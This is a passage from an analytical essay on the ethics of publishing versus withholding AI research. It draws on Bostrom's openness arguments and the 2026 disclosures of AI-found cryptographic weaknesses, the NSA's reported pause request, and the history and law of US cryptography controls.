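Real groups don't judge independently, as Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas acknowledge in a note to *The Unilateralist's Curse*, a 2013 draft of the same argument. AI developers read the same papers, hire from the same universities and may rely on the same outside evaluators. To see the effect, suppose that half the time all ten groups follow a single shared assessment, which is wrong 10 per cent of the time, and that otherwise they judge separately. The table also gives the chance that a majority vote of at least six of the ten would wrongly approve publication.

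| How the ten groups judge | Chance that at least one wrongly publishes | Chance that a majority wrongly approves |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 65% | About 0.015% |
| From one shared assessment half the time | 38% | 5% |
| Always from one shared assessment | 10% | 10% |

When developers share judgements, the unilateralist's curse is weaker because a lone optimist is less likely to appear, but voting is also a less effective remedy. A vote almost eliminates independent errors but does nothing about an error that everyone shares. If developers mostly think alike, asking one well-informed outsider may be more useful than polling another nine developers.

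Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which anyone in this situation should be less willing to act alone. The groups could pool their evidence. If they can't communicate, each could require a higher estimate before acting, in case it is the most optimistic. In one of their examples, the true value of acting and the error in each estimate both have a standard deviation of 1. A lone group can then act on any estimate above zero. If there are two groups, each should act only if its estimate is above 0.54, and if there are four, only if its estimate is above 1.

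The groups could also let a law, an institution or a vote decide, and still argue that the decision was wrong. Molecular biologists did something like this in 1974, when they paused research on recombinant DNA until a conference at Asilomar the following February agreed on guidelines. Voting on a secret is harder because, as the 2013 draft notes, outsiders can't judge a dangerous discovery properly until somebody tells them about it, and by then it is too late to keep it from them. The draft suggests that insiders imagine how informed outsiders would vote, but a group that wants to publish could easily imagine the answer it prefers.

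The most serious objection is that much recognised progress began with people who defied their contemporaries, as Bostrom and colleagues concede. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War even though most others with access presumably thought this was wrong. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum essay, argues that dissenters already face many obstacles, from social pressure to prison, and that anyone who wants to stop them should identify a specific harm. The 2013 draft also raises the worry that the principle would help powerful groups coordinate. If the leading AI companies agreed not to publish, outsiders might find it hard to tell responsible restraint from a cartel.

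Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successful dissenters better than the failures, and that a vote on Ellsberg's leak might have gone the other way if it had included the public. A broader vote would be fairer, but it would require telling the voters the secret. They also discuss *The Progressive*, an American magazine whose staff worked out and published the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb in 1979. Only four governments are thought to have known it until then, and each had kept it secret. The staff believed that secrecy let a small security elite set nuclear policy without public scrutiny. Bostrom and colleagues say it's perhaps too soon to tell whether publishing was a mistake.

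In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) offers a way to decide when the curse matters. A researcher who finds a promising drug molecule with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later trials exist to catch the problem. The curse is dangerous when no later check will catch the mistake, which is most likely when the chance of disaster is small, regulation is weak and the technology is new. Armstrong thought that future AI would meet all three conditions. This is a better guide than general conformity or general defiance, and it provides the specific kind of reason called for in the forum essay.

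In the GPT-2 case, too, several groups could have published a copy of the model, and it took only two students to do so. But OpenAI found no strong evidence of misuse afterwards, so the students may well have been right to publish. The 65 per cent figure applies only when publication is a mistake. Having many independent groups also makes it likely that at least one will publish when publication would be beneficial.

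### Outside scrutiny

People are better at judging how capable their own AI system is than how safe it is. Capability gets tested every day, while a safety mistake may stay hidden until something goes badly wrong. Bostrom suggests in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) that outside researchers may therefore contribute more to safety than to performance. They are less exposed to a company's groupthink and may care more about the public good.

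Cryptography has relied on this kind of scrutiny for decades. In its joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) wrote, "Systems earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them." *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026), published in July, described two attacks that Claude Mythos Preview had helped the company's researchers find. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme intended to resist quantum computers. The other targeted a reduced version of AES, the most widely used block cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use.

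Publication let outsiders examine both the HAWK attack and the AES result. In *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green says the HAWK attack is easy to check, because anyone with the code can run it for a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme and see whether it recovers the keys. The AES result is a subtler speed-up and much harder to check. A computer-verified proof can help, but experts still have to check that it proves the right statement. Green, quoted in Willison (2026), adds that there could be no better time for AI to become good at finding attacks, since the world is now choosing new algorithms and public attacks could show which ones deserve confidence.

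Supporters of withholding can accept nearly all of this. Public attacks on HAWK were useful because people could abandon or repair the scheme before depending on it. But if a weak algorithm already protects bank transfers and will take years to replace, publishing the attack gives the details to criminals as well as reviewers. A company can instead show its results to a few trusted experts. Bostrom makes a similar distinction in the 2017 paper. He judges openness about safety techniques to be good as long as it doesn't reveal too much else, and openness about science and code to be far more mixed.

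In private review, the company usually chooses the reviewers and decides what they may report, which weakens the review. Anthropic, for example, redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. A company that withholds a method for safety reasons still has good reason to publish as much evidence about the danger as it can, including evidence that makes the company look bad.

### Power

Secrecy also gives power to whoever keeps the secret. Krakovna (2016) observes in *Clopen AI* that many people justifiably fear letting a few people create general AI and choose its values. Elon Musk gave this as a reason for founding OpenAI in 2015, arguing that the best defence against misuse was for as many people as possible to have AI.

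The cryptographic discoveries revived this argument. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) objects that two companies and the officials they consult are becoming the private owners of knowledge about where the internet's cryptography fails. In the opinion piece *Encryption isn't broken. The way AI labs handled it is*, Vegter (2026) considers the scare overblown and worries more about the US National Security Agency's push to control cryptography research.

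This argument doesn't assume bad intentions, which is one of its strengths. Even if the companies and officials use what they know only to protect people, everyone else still has to trust them and has no way to find out if they stop. People can reasonably object to depending on somebody's goodwill, even while it lasts.

But publishing spreads power less evenly than Musk hoped. Bostrom argues that if everyone knows the same methods, the advantage goes to whoever has the most computing power, and rich companies and governments can buy more of it. But if only one final insight is missing, openness gives small groups a better chance. Spreading power isn't always good, either. Nobody would publish instructions for making smallpox to reduce inequality between states. If attack eventually becomes much easier than defence in some field, every additional group that can attack makes disaster more likely.

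Whittlestone and Ovadya think proper institutions could reduce the tension. If a legitimate public process governed publication, researchers could withhold a dangerous result without a company gaining sole control over it. Frontier AI still had no such process in late 2026. Until it does, the argument from power is more convincing as an objection to companies and security agencies deciding alone than as a case for publishing everything.

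### Access for poorer institutions and countries

The Montréal Declaration asks for everyone to have access to fundamental knowledge and digital tools. Software costs almost nothing to copy, but a university that can't afford to develop a frontier model depends on what richer organisations share. If they share less, scientists in poor countries can study and adapt less of the technology, even though it will affect their countries too.

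Companies can reply that withheld models are still available as a service, sometimes for free, and that most people want to use AI rather than study how it works. Most people do, but a service can become unavailable, as two Anthropic models did for almost three weeks in June 2026. A university in Nairobi that had downloaded an open model could have kept working during that time.

Poorer countries may also suffer more from misuse, because their hospitals and banks often have fewer security staff and older equipment. An open model could help a researcher in Nairobi and also help somebody attack a nearby hospital. Wealthy developers sometimes invoke poor countries to argue for either side, but it would be better to ask the people who live there.

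### Scientific freedom

Some people value openness for its own sake. Scientists form a community whose members share, criticise and build on each other's findings, and scientists who have to ask permission to speak have lost something even if they always get it. The sociologist Robert Merton treated the common ownership of knowledge as one of the norms of science. Whittlestone and Ovadya accept that anyone who holds openness as a fundamental value may object to restriction whatever the evidence about risk.

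Few people treat scientific freedom as absolute, and scientists already accept limits on it, such as those that protect patients' privacy. It also allows researchers to publish without obliging them to. The argument is therefore strongest against a government that forbids publication, weaker against an employer that forbids it, and very weak against researchers who choose to withhold a result. Many proposals for withholding ask only for voluntary restraint, so scientific freedom is not an objection to them.

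### Mixed motives

A company can cite safety to protect a trade secret or make its product sound impressive. Critics suspected this in 2019, and more money is at stake now. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes how OpenAI and Anthropic, while preparing for potentially record-breaking share sales, were trying to convince investors that they were growing fast and governments that their models were safe. OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of hacking ability and that only trusted testers would have access to its strongest hacking capabilities at first. Restricting access may be responsible, but investors also learn from the announcement how powerful the product is.

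*Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026), a case study of OpenAI's publications, found that talk of safety had largely replaced talk of ethics, and that terms such as "harm" and "bias" tended to appear in a technical or reputational context. Word counts can't establish a motive, but they suggest that OpenAI presents these matters more as engineering problems than as moral ones.

A company that benefits from withholding research may still be right that publishing it is dangerous. Companies can also profit from openness. Bostrom notes that some give software away to sell support for it, and that some researchers prefer employers that let them publish because it builds their reputations. Critics who suspect a company's motives would do better to ask whether outsiders can check its claims. Its motives matter much less if it gives its evidence to independent experts and sets a date for reconsidering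 its decision.

### Present benefits and future risks

People who agree about all of this can still disagree about how far ahead to look. In the 2017 paper, Bostrom expected nearly any increase in openness to do more good than harm in the near term, mainly because existing techniques would spread faster and more cheaply. He found the medium term less clear, because companies might invest less in research if rivals could copy it, but researchers would also duplicate less of one another's work.

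Bostrom's main long-term concern was a race to build AI far more capable than people. Developers who share their methods will be closer together near the finish. Suppose the leader has a working system but needs another six months to make sure people can control it. With a two-year lead it can wait, but with a two-month lead it may lose first place to somebody less careful. A safeguard that makes the system much slower creates the same difficulty. But a closer race also makes it less likely that one small group will capture all the benefits.

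The choice between publishing and withholding depends partly on whose interests count. Almost 1 per cent of the world's population dies each year, and very advanced AI might save many of those people, so someone who prioritises people alive today has a strong reason to want faster progress. Someone who gives future generations equal weight might accept a long delay to slightly reduce the chance of a catastrophe that could prevent those generations from existing. Better data on attackers and patches won't resolve this disagreement.

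Bostrom considered a compromise in which developers would be open at first and become secretive as the technology grew more dangerous. Early openness might do little harm, since most ideas would have spread by the critical time anyway. But if developers can stop sharing whenever they like, their early openness doesn't assure others that they will share in the benefits. The permanence of publication is an advantage here, because a promise to share is more credible when the developer can't take it back.

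The leading American companies have since become more secretive, but they haven't gained much time to slow down. In 2026 open-weight models were on average about four months behind the best closed ones, so a leader that paused for six months might lose its lead even to models anyone can download. This could mean that secrecy doesn't work, or that the gap would be even smaller without it, and nobody can observe what would have happened if the companies had been more open.

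### Ideas and weights

Bostrom's 2017 paper defines openness as publishing source code, algorithms and scientific insights. Much of the debate in 2026 is about model weights, and several of the moral arguments become stronger or weaker when applied to weights.

| Argument | Publishing an idea or method | Releasing model weights |
|---|---|---|
| Publication is permanent | Strong, unless others are close to the same idea | Strong: the developer can't repair or recall the copies |
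| Responsibility for misuse | Weak for a general method, strong for a specific attack | Strong: the developer can test the model for dangerous abilities first |
| Unilateralist's curse | Strong if many groups have the idea | Weak for one company's model, stronger once several have similar models |
| Outside scrutiny | Strong: readers can check the reasoning | Partial: outsiders can test the model but not see how the company trained it |
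| Spreading power | Weak if using the idea takes a fortune in computing | Stronger: small organisations can run models they couldn't train |
| Access | Mainly helps those with enough chips and skill | Strong: users can keep a copy that nobody can switch off |
| Scientific freedom | Strong: the idea is itself a contribution to knowledge | Weaker: weights are mainly something to use, though researchers also study them |

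Scientific freedom and criticism are therefore mostly reasons to publish ideas. Independence from large companies is mostly a reason to release weights, which also give an attacker the most ready-made ability. Someone could consistently support publishing nearly all AI research and oppose releasing the weights of the most dangerous models. It would be harder to defend releasing those weights while withholding research, unless the particular idea withheld were unusually dangerous.

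Some ideas have scientific value, but an attacker could use them almost as readily as a downloaded model. A practical way of breaking a cipher is one example.

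## Who decided what to disclose when AI models found weaknesses in cryptography?

In July and November 2026, Anthropic published attacks on cryptography that its models had found. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had found weaknesses in cryptography already in use, but they released almost no details. In July, Anthropic had written that researchers should consider how to react if a model found an attack with an immediate real-world impact. It said the answer would need input from universities, government and industry, but nobody had agreed on one by December.

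### HAWK and a shortened AES

HAWK is a digital signature scheme, which lets a computer check that a message or website is genuine. HAWK's designers had entered it in a NIST competition for signatures that could withstand quantum computers. A large enough quantum computer, if anyone builds one, could break most of the signature schemes in use today.

Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years before Claude Mythos Preview found a much better attack on it in about 60 hours, with occasional human guidance and at a cost of roughly $100,000. The attack cut the expected work of recovering a key for a small version of HAWK from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions are still impractical to attack, but HAWK's keys would have to double in size to provide the intended security, which removes much of the scheme's appeal.

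The AES result was less consequential. AES scrambles data in ten rounds, but the attack works only on a seven-round version. It is at least 200 times faster than the best previous attack but still completely impractical.

Anthropic told HAWK's designers in June, gave the US government and industry partners advance copies of its research, and consulted academics. On 28 July it published both papers and notified NIST's public mailing list. Anthropic itself decided to publish, because neither attack threatened a system in use and NIST runs its competitions to find weaknesses before adopting a scheme. It also needed outside help checking the work, since its researchers weren't cryptographers and two of them had spent nearly a month satisfying themselves that the AES attack was correct.

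### The lattice papers

Anthropic's next results concerned lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Some problems about these grids appear to be hard even for a quantum computer, and two of NIST's post-quantum standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on that difficulty for their security. Governments and companies had already begun adopting these standards, so a serious flaw in them would have affected far more people than the flaw in HAWK did.

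Anthropic sent drafts to independent cryptographers and the US government on 16 November and published four papers on 30 November, according to *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026). The main paper describes a quantum algorithm that would beat every known attack on the puzzles if they were large enough. At the sizes in NIST's standards, it is far slower than existing attacks, which are already far too slow to use. The other three papers strengthened confidence in a slower kind of lattice cryptography.

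The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of 21 cryptographers, published its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) the same day. The panel estimated that breaking even the smallest versions of the two standards would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. It expected the attack to improve but didn't know whether any improvement would matter in practice. It advised organisations to keep moving to post-quantum cryptography, and urged AI developers to report what they had tried, which systems they had failed to break and how much effort they had spent on each.

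Anthropic again made the final decision. It said the results had no practical consequences for current systems and that it was publishing them so that others could check the work. Publication was riskier than in July because other people might improve the attack. But any attacker would also need a quantum computer far more powerful than any available today, which gives defenders time to respond.

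The panel was new. *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* (Otto, 2026), published the day before the assessment, reported that the panel's website didn't explain how it would choose cases or whether it had any formal authority. Steve Weis, an Anthropic employee, had drawn attention to the panel but said it was independent of the company. Several members had already had Anthropic's drafts for almost two weeks. Anthropic therefore chose at least some of its own reviewers, although anyone could check their conclusions against the papers.

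### Weaknesses in cryptography already in use

The joint statement of 5 December contains few facts. Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI had separately found the weaknesses "in recent months" while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics, were unrelated to the lattice papers and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies did not consider them an immediate threat to the public.

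The companies told the US government first and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings, declined to publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery, and didn't name the affected algorithms. The US National Security Agency (NSA) briefed the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which provided some outside confirmation. Constantin reported that the centre's chief technical officer, Ollie Whitehouse, called the discovery new and valid.

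It is less clear who made the decision this time. The two companies signed the statement, but officials had influenced its content and timing. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the next day that the government had "correctly" decided it should determine who sees what and when.

The companies did not explicitly say why they withheld the methods, but the likely reason is that attackers could use them before everyone had replaced the affected systems. The statement mentions the need to move "responsibly and quickly" and the value of giving defenders time. The risk of attack is a weaker reason for keeping the discovery dates secret, because the dates would be little help to attackers but would let outsiders work out how long the companies and the government had waited before warning anyone.

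### A week of confusing warnings

On 28 November, the *Guardian* reported rumours that AI developers were holding back important findings about cryptography. The first official public warning came on 2 December, when the NSA told operators of the government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. In a joint statement the same day, the NSA, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the White House cyber office said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use, but that there was no "immediate and widespread threat".

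Eight technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the call to move faster. In Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, the cryptography researcher Edoardo Persichetti calls such a warning from the NSA "quite rare".

Many readers could not tell which discovery the officials meant. Matishak and Martin (2026) wrote in *Feds* on 2 December that it was unclear whether the warning concerned the lattice papers Anthropic had published two days before. Ben-Sasson (2026) treated the NSA's warning as one about quantum computers in *Will AI really defeat cryptography?* on 4 December. Ben-Sasson had worked in cryptography for nearly three decades, so other readers' confusion is understandable.

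NIST's statement on 3 December did little to help. In it, the agency expressed confidence in the post-quantum standards and told organisations to replace older cryptography faster. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026), the independent cybersecurity expert Soghoian points out that the statement named no algorithms and seemed to address only Anthropic's published research.

People who seemed to know more disagreed about how worried to be. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, who had received a briefing. Prince called the matter urgent and advised people to assume that it affected RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, the two main methods that protect web connections. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought people were reading too much into the warnings. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government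 encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reports that other experts also urged calm because there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

Some of the confusion came from the word "broken". Cryptographers may call an algorithm broken when somebody finds an attack that takes less work than the designers intended, even if the attack would take longer than the age of the universe. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the developers had not cracked encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

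Keeping the algorithms' names secret worked only partly. The NSA told operators to remove several methods, and Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, inferred from this guidance that 256-bit elliptic curves were probably much weaker than people had thought. Schneier said a reliable source had told him that one such curve was broken. On 7 December, the *New York Times* identified elliptic-curve cryptography as an area of concern. Capable attackers could read the same guidance and reports, while ordinary system owners still had no official advice on what to replace first.

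The secrecy also had drawbacks. Bitcoin, which relies on elliptic curves, fell sharply in value. On 3 December the owners of four wallets that had been inactive since bitcoin's first year moved 50 bitcoins from each to newer address formats. Soghoian worries that frightened organisations will rush to replace their cryptography without proper testing and take important systems offline. Google and the software community Mozilla also brought forward their changes, which may have been the result officials wanted.

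### The reported request to stop looking

VandeHei reports that the AI developers and the government had begun talking privately that summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and a testing centre within NIST that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics relevant to breaking encryption. The administration asked them to pause that work. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the results.

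On 6 December, Reuters cited two anonymous sources in reporting that all three companies had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request (carried by Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, 2026). One source said that Anthropic had held off on such work since October, and Google's research had reportedly almost stopped in November. VandeHei wrote the same day that it was unclear whether all three had complied. Constantin notes in *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (2026) that nobody had previously reported Google's pause.

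The NSA was also considering longer-term rules, Reuters' sources said:

- People in the AI industry who do sensitive cryptography work would need US security clearances.
- Companies would limit their customers' ability to use AI to find weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms.
- The NSA would get a "first look" at significant findings.

Reuters couldn't establish whether these would be legal requirements, how widely they would apply or which agency would enforce them. On 8 December, the NSA responded to reports that it had requested a pause, saying it was working with AI companies to protect their research and staff from foreign spies and did not want to slow technological progress (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). The statement doesn't rule out a request for a narrow pause, which several news organisations had reported separately and which fits Altman's public comments.

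On 8 December Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, suggested that governments might reserve some dangerous AI capabilities, including the ability to break encryption, for public institutions and national laboratories. By then Anthropic had banned customers from using Claude to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography or to solve the mathematical problems behind it. The ban covers even customers Anthropic has vetted for other security work. Anthropic expected the new safeguards to affect fewer than 0.006 per cent of sessions on its Opus models, but acknowledged that they might block legitimate work in number theory and the design of new cryptography.

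### Secrecy about a result and limits on research

*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) accepts that a company may keep an attack secret but opposes slowing research. Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer at MIT, thinks companies should disclose dangerous weaknesses carefully because people need time to assess them and protect their systems, but that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from finding the same weaknesses. Goldwasser also co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but the argument doesn't depend on its success.

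Anthropic and OpenAI cited Goldwasser's argument in their joint statement and said they tested their models' ability to break cryptography to find weaknesses early. If Reuters' sources were right, both companies had already paused some of this research. They may have complied with the request while disagreeing with it, but nothing in the statement indicates that they had received one.

Grubbs (2026), a University of Michigan cryptographer, makes the most detailed objection to the restrictions in *Un cri de cœur chiffré*. Colleagues had told Grubbs that AI models were refusing ordinary academic research requests that they would have helped with a few weeks earlier. Engineers also need these models to understand new attacks, find vulnerable systems and design replacements. Grubbs expects large companies to negotiate exceptions, leaving small companies and independent researchers without access.

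Grubbs fears that, in the longer term, some cryptographers will leave the United States and others will join AI companies, where their work will become increasingly secret. Anthropic's estimate suggests that few sessions will be affected at first. But cryptographers are a tiny fraction of Claude's users, so a rule that affects almost nobody else could still greatly affect their field.

In *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that the government should control how these discoveries are handled, because somebody has to decide and the government is by far the best equipped. A private company can't weigh the effects on intelligence, military networks and allies. VandeHei adds that the NSA is the only federal agency with enough skilled staff to test the best models and deal with an unexpected encryption crisis. A pause also leaves fewer results for a foreign government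 to steal.

Mowshowitz concedes that the pause has serious drawbacks. It might gain between a few months and two years, during which defenders won't know what AI could break. Models will keep improving in the meantime, so if the companies resumed their research, they might find many weaknesses at once. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind. Mowshowitz expects Chinese models to take closer to 12 months to reach similar discoveries in cryptography.

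Critics reply that other countries will continue the research. Soghoian told Reuters that there was "no way to maintain a monopoly over math". Industry leaders and independent experts also argued that research controls would harm national security (Geller, 2026, *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions*).

The NSA has a conflict of interest because it protects American systems and also breaks other people's codes. Seeing every significant finding first would help it warn the public, but would also let it exploit a weakness before anyone else knew. Soghoian asks whether the agency already knew about these weaknesses, which nobody outside it can determine. It did issue a warning in December, sooner than the companies expected. Even if a government is the right body to decide what to disclose, it can still need rules on how long any agency may keep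 a weakness secret.

### Earlier attempts to control cryptography

The NSA has tried to restrict academic cryptography before. In the late 1970s its director, Bobby Inman, warned publicly that open research could harm national security. The American Council on Education, an association of universities, convened a study group, which recommended in 1981 that researchers voluntarily send their papers to the NSA before publication. The agency would explain any objections as far as secrecy allowed, and authors and journals could ignore its advice. One member of the group, the computer scientist George Davida, dissented because he thought the NSA had not shown that restraint was necessary.

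Some researchers submitted papers to the NSA. By most accounts, the agency objected to only a handful, and the practice faded as the field grew. The system also let researchers continue their work, whereas the reported pause of 2026 stops them from making discoveries.

In 1987 the US Patent Office, at the Army's request, imposed a secrecy order on an identification method that three researchers in Israel had invented and already presented publicly. Officials soon withdrew the order. In 2026 one of Reuters' sources raised the possibility that the US government might similarly classify work by foreign cryptographers and forbid them from seeing it.

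In the 1990s the government used export controls instead. Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program and a paper explaining it. The State Department treated the program as a munition, so he would have needed a licence to publish it where foreigners could read it. He sued in 1995, and a federal judge ruled that source code was speech protected by the First Amendment. In 1999 an appeals panel agreed, two to one, that the licensing system was unconstitutional.

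The full appeals court withdrew the panel's opinion in Bernstein's favor when it agreed to rehear the case, so his victory isn't settled law, though it is often treated that way. The government relaxed its rules in January 2000, before any rehearing, and a judge eventually dismissed the case. Another federal appeals court also ruled in 2000 that source code is protected speech. These decisions make it harder to ban publishing code, but neither they nor the Supreme Court has settled when national security could justify a ban.

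The old controls failed partly because anyone with an ordinary computer could write or copy encryption software. In late 2026, only a few companies had the strongest models, so the government had far fewer people to persuade. That advantage will last only until comparable models become widely available.

### What US law allows

A prior restraint is an order or licensing rule that stops someone from publishing, rather than punishing them afterwards. US courts start with a heavy presumption against it. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that he could not say publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the nation or its people.

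The government won temporarily in a more technical case in 1979, when a federal judge ordered *The Progressive* not to publish its article on the hydrogen bomb. The judge relied partly on the Atomic Energy Act, which restricts information about nuclear weapons even when the government didn't produce it. The government dropped the case about six months later, after a newspaper published similar material, so no higher court decided whether the order was lawful.

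Cryptography has no equivalent of the Atomic Energy Act. If the government asked a judge to stop a company from publishing the 2026 weaknesses, it would also have to explain its own statement that they posed no immediate and widespread threat. The government would have a much stronger case against publishing a detailed attack that criminals could use at once.

Officials have easier ways to prevent publication than seeking an injunction. They can ask a company to stay silent, and the company is free to agree, but the request can be unconstitutional if officials use threats to suppress speech. People who receive security clearances sign agreements that restrict what they can publish, and in 1980 the Supreme Court enforced such an agreement against a former CIA officer. The clearance rule that the NSA is reportedly considering could therefore control publication by contract, without a court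 having to approve each ban. The law is less settled on rules about whether a company may run a model to search for attacks, because those rules restrict research before there is anything to publish.

The Export Administration Regulations generally don't apply to unclassified technology that its owner releases to the public without restrictions, for instance in a journal, at an open conference or on a website. They also exempt much fundamental research that researchers intend to publish. Encryption software has some special rules, including a requirement to notify the government when publishing code for certain non-standard encryption methods.

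This exemption can give companies an incentive to publish dangerous results, because publishing them for everyone can be easier than sharing them with selected defenders. Once a company publishes an attack, foreigners can generally read it without a licence. If the company withholds the attack for safety, the exemption may not apply, and the company may need permission to discuss controlled technical details with a foreign expert or even a foreign employee.

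### What China's draft exempts

China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies on 16 October 2026. AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026) that the draft exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases. It would also simplify licensing for open-source exports. The controls would cover deploying restricted models abroad but not foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or programming interfaces.

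China, like the United States, restricts published work less than private technical knowledge. But the Chinese exemption applies to technology that is "already" public, so it is unclear whether it covers the first publication of a listed technology. Simplified licensing suggests that an open-source developer might still need approval. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026).

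China already regulates the disclosure of software flaws more directly. Since September 2021, makers of network products have had to report flaws to the industry ministry within two days. Researchers generally may not publish a flaw before the maker has a remedy, or give unpublished details to foreign organisations other than the maker. The rules were written for flaws in products, and it is unclear how they would apply to a weakness in the mathematics that thousands of products share. They still mean that China's government may learn of many flaws before the public does, much as the NSA would under its first-look proposal.

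### Which steps had rules?

The companies could follow part of the coordinated disclosure procedure used for software. They reported the weaknesses privately, and the public received advice on what to install before any details came out. But a cryptographic algorithm has no single maker who can send everyone a patch. If NIST changes its standard, software companies, banks, governments and many others must still replace their own systems.

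| Step | HAWK and AES, July | Lattices, November | Cryptography in use, December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private report | Established for HAWK: its designers and then NIST's mailing list | Partly improvised: the government and selected cryptographers | Improvised: the US government, which briefed Britain |
| Independent checking | Academics first, then anyone | A newly formed panel, then anyone | Only people with access to the secret findings |
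| Remedy | Change or abandon HAWK; none needed for AES | None needed yet | Established: NIST's post-quantum standards |
| Public advice | A technical notice to people assessing HAWK | Recommendations from the panel | Official warnings without the algorithms' names |
| Publication date | Coordinated with HAWK's designers | Chosen by Anthropic | None announced |

The most important omission is a date for publishing the December findings. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027. Federal deadlines for the most important systems fall in 2030 and 2031, and agencies have until 2035 to finish the rest, although NIST has said it will soon announce a faster timetable for retiring older cryptography. If the companies wait for everyone to finish, they will have to keep the findings secret for years. Two of them found these weaknesses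 separately within months, and other developers may need only months more.

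## Do missing standards justify restricting publication?

Anthropic and OpenAI withheld their December findings although no agreed rule told them to. Some people treat the lack of agreed rules as itself a reason to withhold dangerous work. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Some AI advances make grave misuse easier.
2. Agreed, enforceable standards would keep that risk acceptable.
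3. Frontier AI has no such standards.
4. Withholding would lower the risk at a bearable cost.
5. Therefore developers should withhold some advances.

The conclusion is modest, since a single advance that deserved withholding would make it true. Most defenders of openness would probably withhold a ready-made attack on hospital software. Premises 1 and 4 also nearly establish the conclusion by themselves. If an advance would help attackers, and withholding it would do more good than harm, the developer should withhold it regardless of how many standards exist.

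Premises 2 and 3 turn this judgement about one advance into a policy for the field. They imply that developers should withhold more now than they will need to once the standards are in place. But if standards couldn't have contained the misuse, having them won't make publication safe.

### Easier than what?

Tests of hacking ability leave little doubt that the first premise is true of some advances. But an advance makes misuse easier only if it improves on what attackers can already get. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, a mathematical study of when to release model weights, Commey (2026) counts a substitute as adequate only for a particular capability. One model might replace another at finding software flaws but be unable to break into a network unaided. So a developer can't show that a release is harmless by pointing to a downloadable model with a similar overall score.

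The third premise is true of limits on dangerous capabilities, which developers still mostly set for themselves. However, the standard that would contain a particular danger may have nothing to do with AI. In December, NIST's post-quantum standards already existed, but many systems were at risk because they hadn't adopted them. A finished standard for frontier AI wouldn't have upgraded those systems.

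### Standards and the people who ignore them

The second premise is the weakest. A boiler code works because no owner wants a boiler to burst, and inspectors can correct owners who are careless or stingy. A similar code for AI models would not stop someone who downloads a model to attack a water company, because that person would not apply for a certificate.

As an example of careless use, Shevlane and Dafoe describe a student who releases a supposedly harmless computer worm (a program that copies itself from machine to machine), which spreads much faster than expected. A standard for containing such experiments could have prevented that accident, but it wouldn't have stopped a student who wanted to do damage.

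Standards can restrain malicious users who have to go through a company that complies, even if those users don't agree to the standards. If a developer keeps a model on its own servers, a standard could require it to check who its customers are, watch for attacks and test its safeguards in a set way. The same approach works for other companies that malicious users depend on, such as DNA suppliers. Grubbs notes that Microsoft's Brad Smith has called for cloud providers to verify their customers.

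Once the weights or the method are public, no company can refuse to let someone use them. A standard could therefore reduce misuse mainly by forbidding certain releases in advance, such as the release of any model that passes a given hacking test. Such a standard would itself require withholding, so standards are not really an alternative to withholding weights and ideas. A good standard might require developers to withhold more than they do now.

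A limit on model capability wouldn't settle the question either. Commey notes that two equally capable models can call for different release policies if attackers can find a substitute for one of them sooner, or if defenders are better prepared for it. Standards may also come too late. A commenter on a forum post about AI standards, who had written an earlier report on the subject, doubts that standards can easily influence the leading developers, because standards mostly spread good practice from those developers to everyone else. Yet the leading developers are the most likely to produce a dangerous advance first.

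### Whom does withholding delay?

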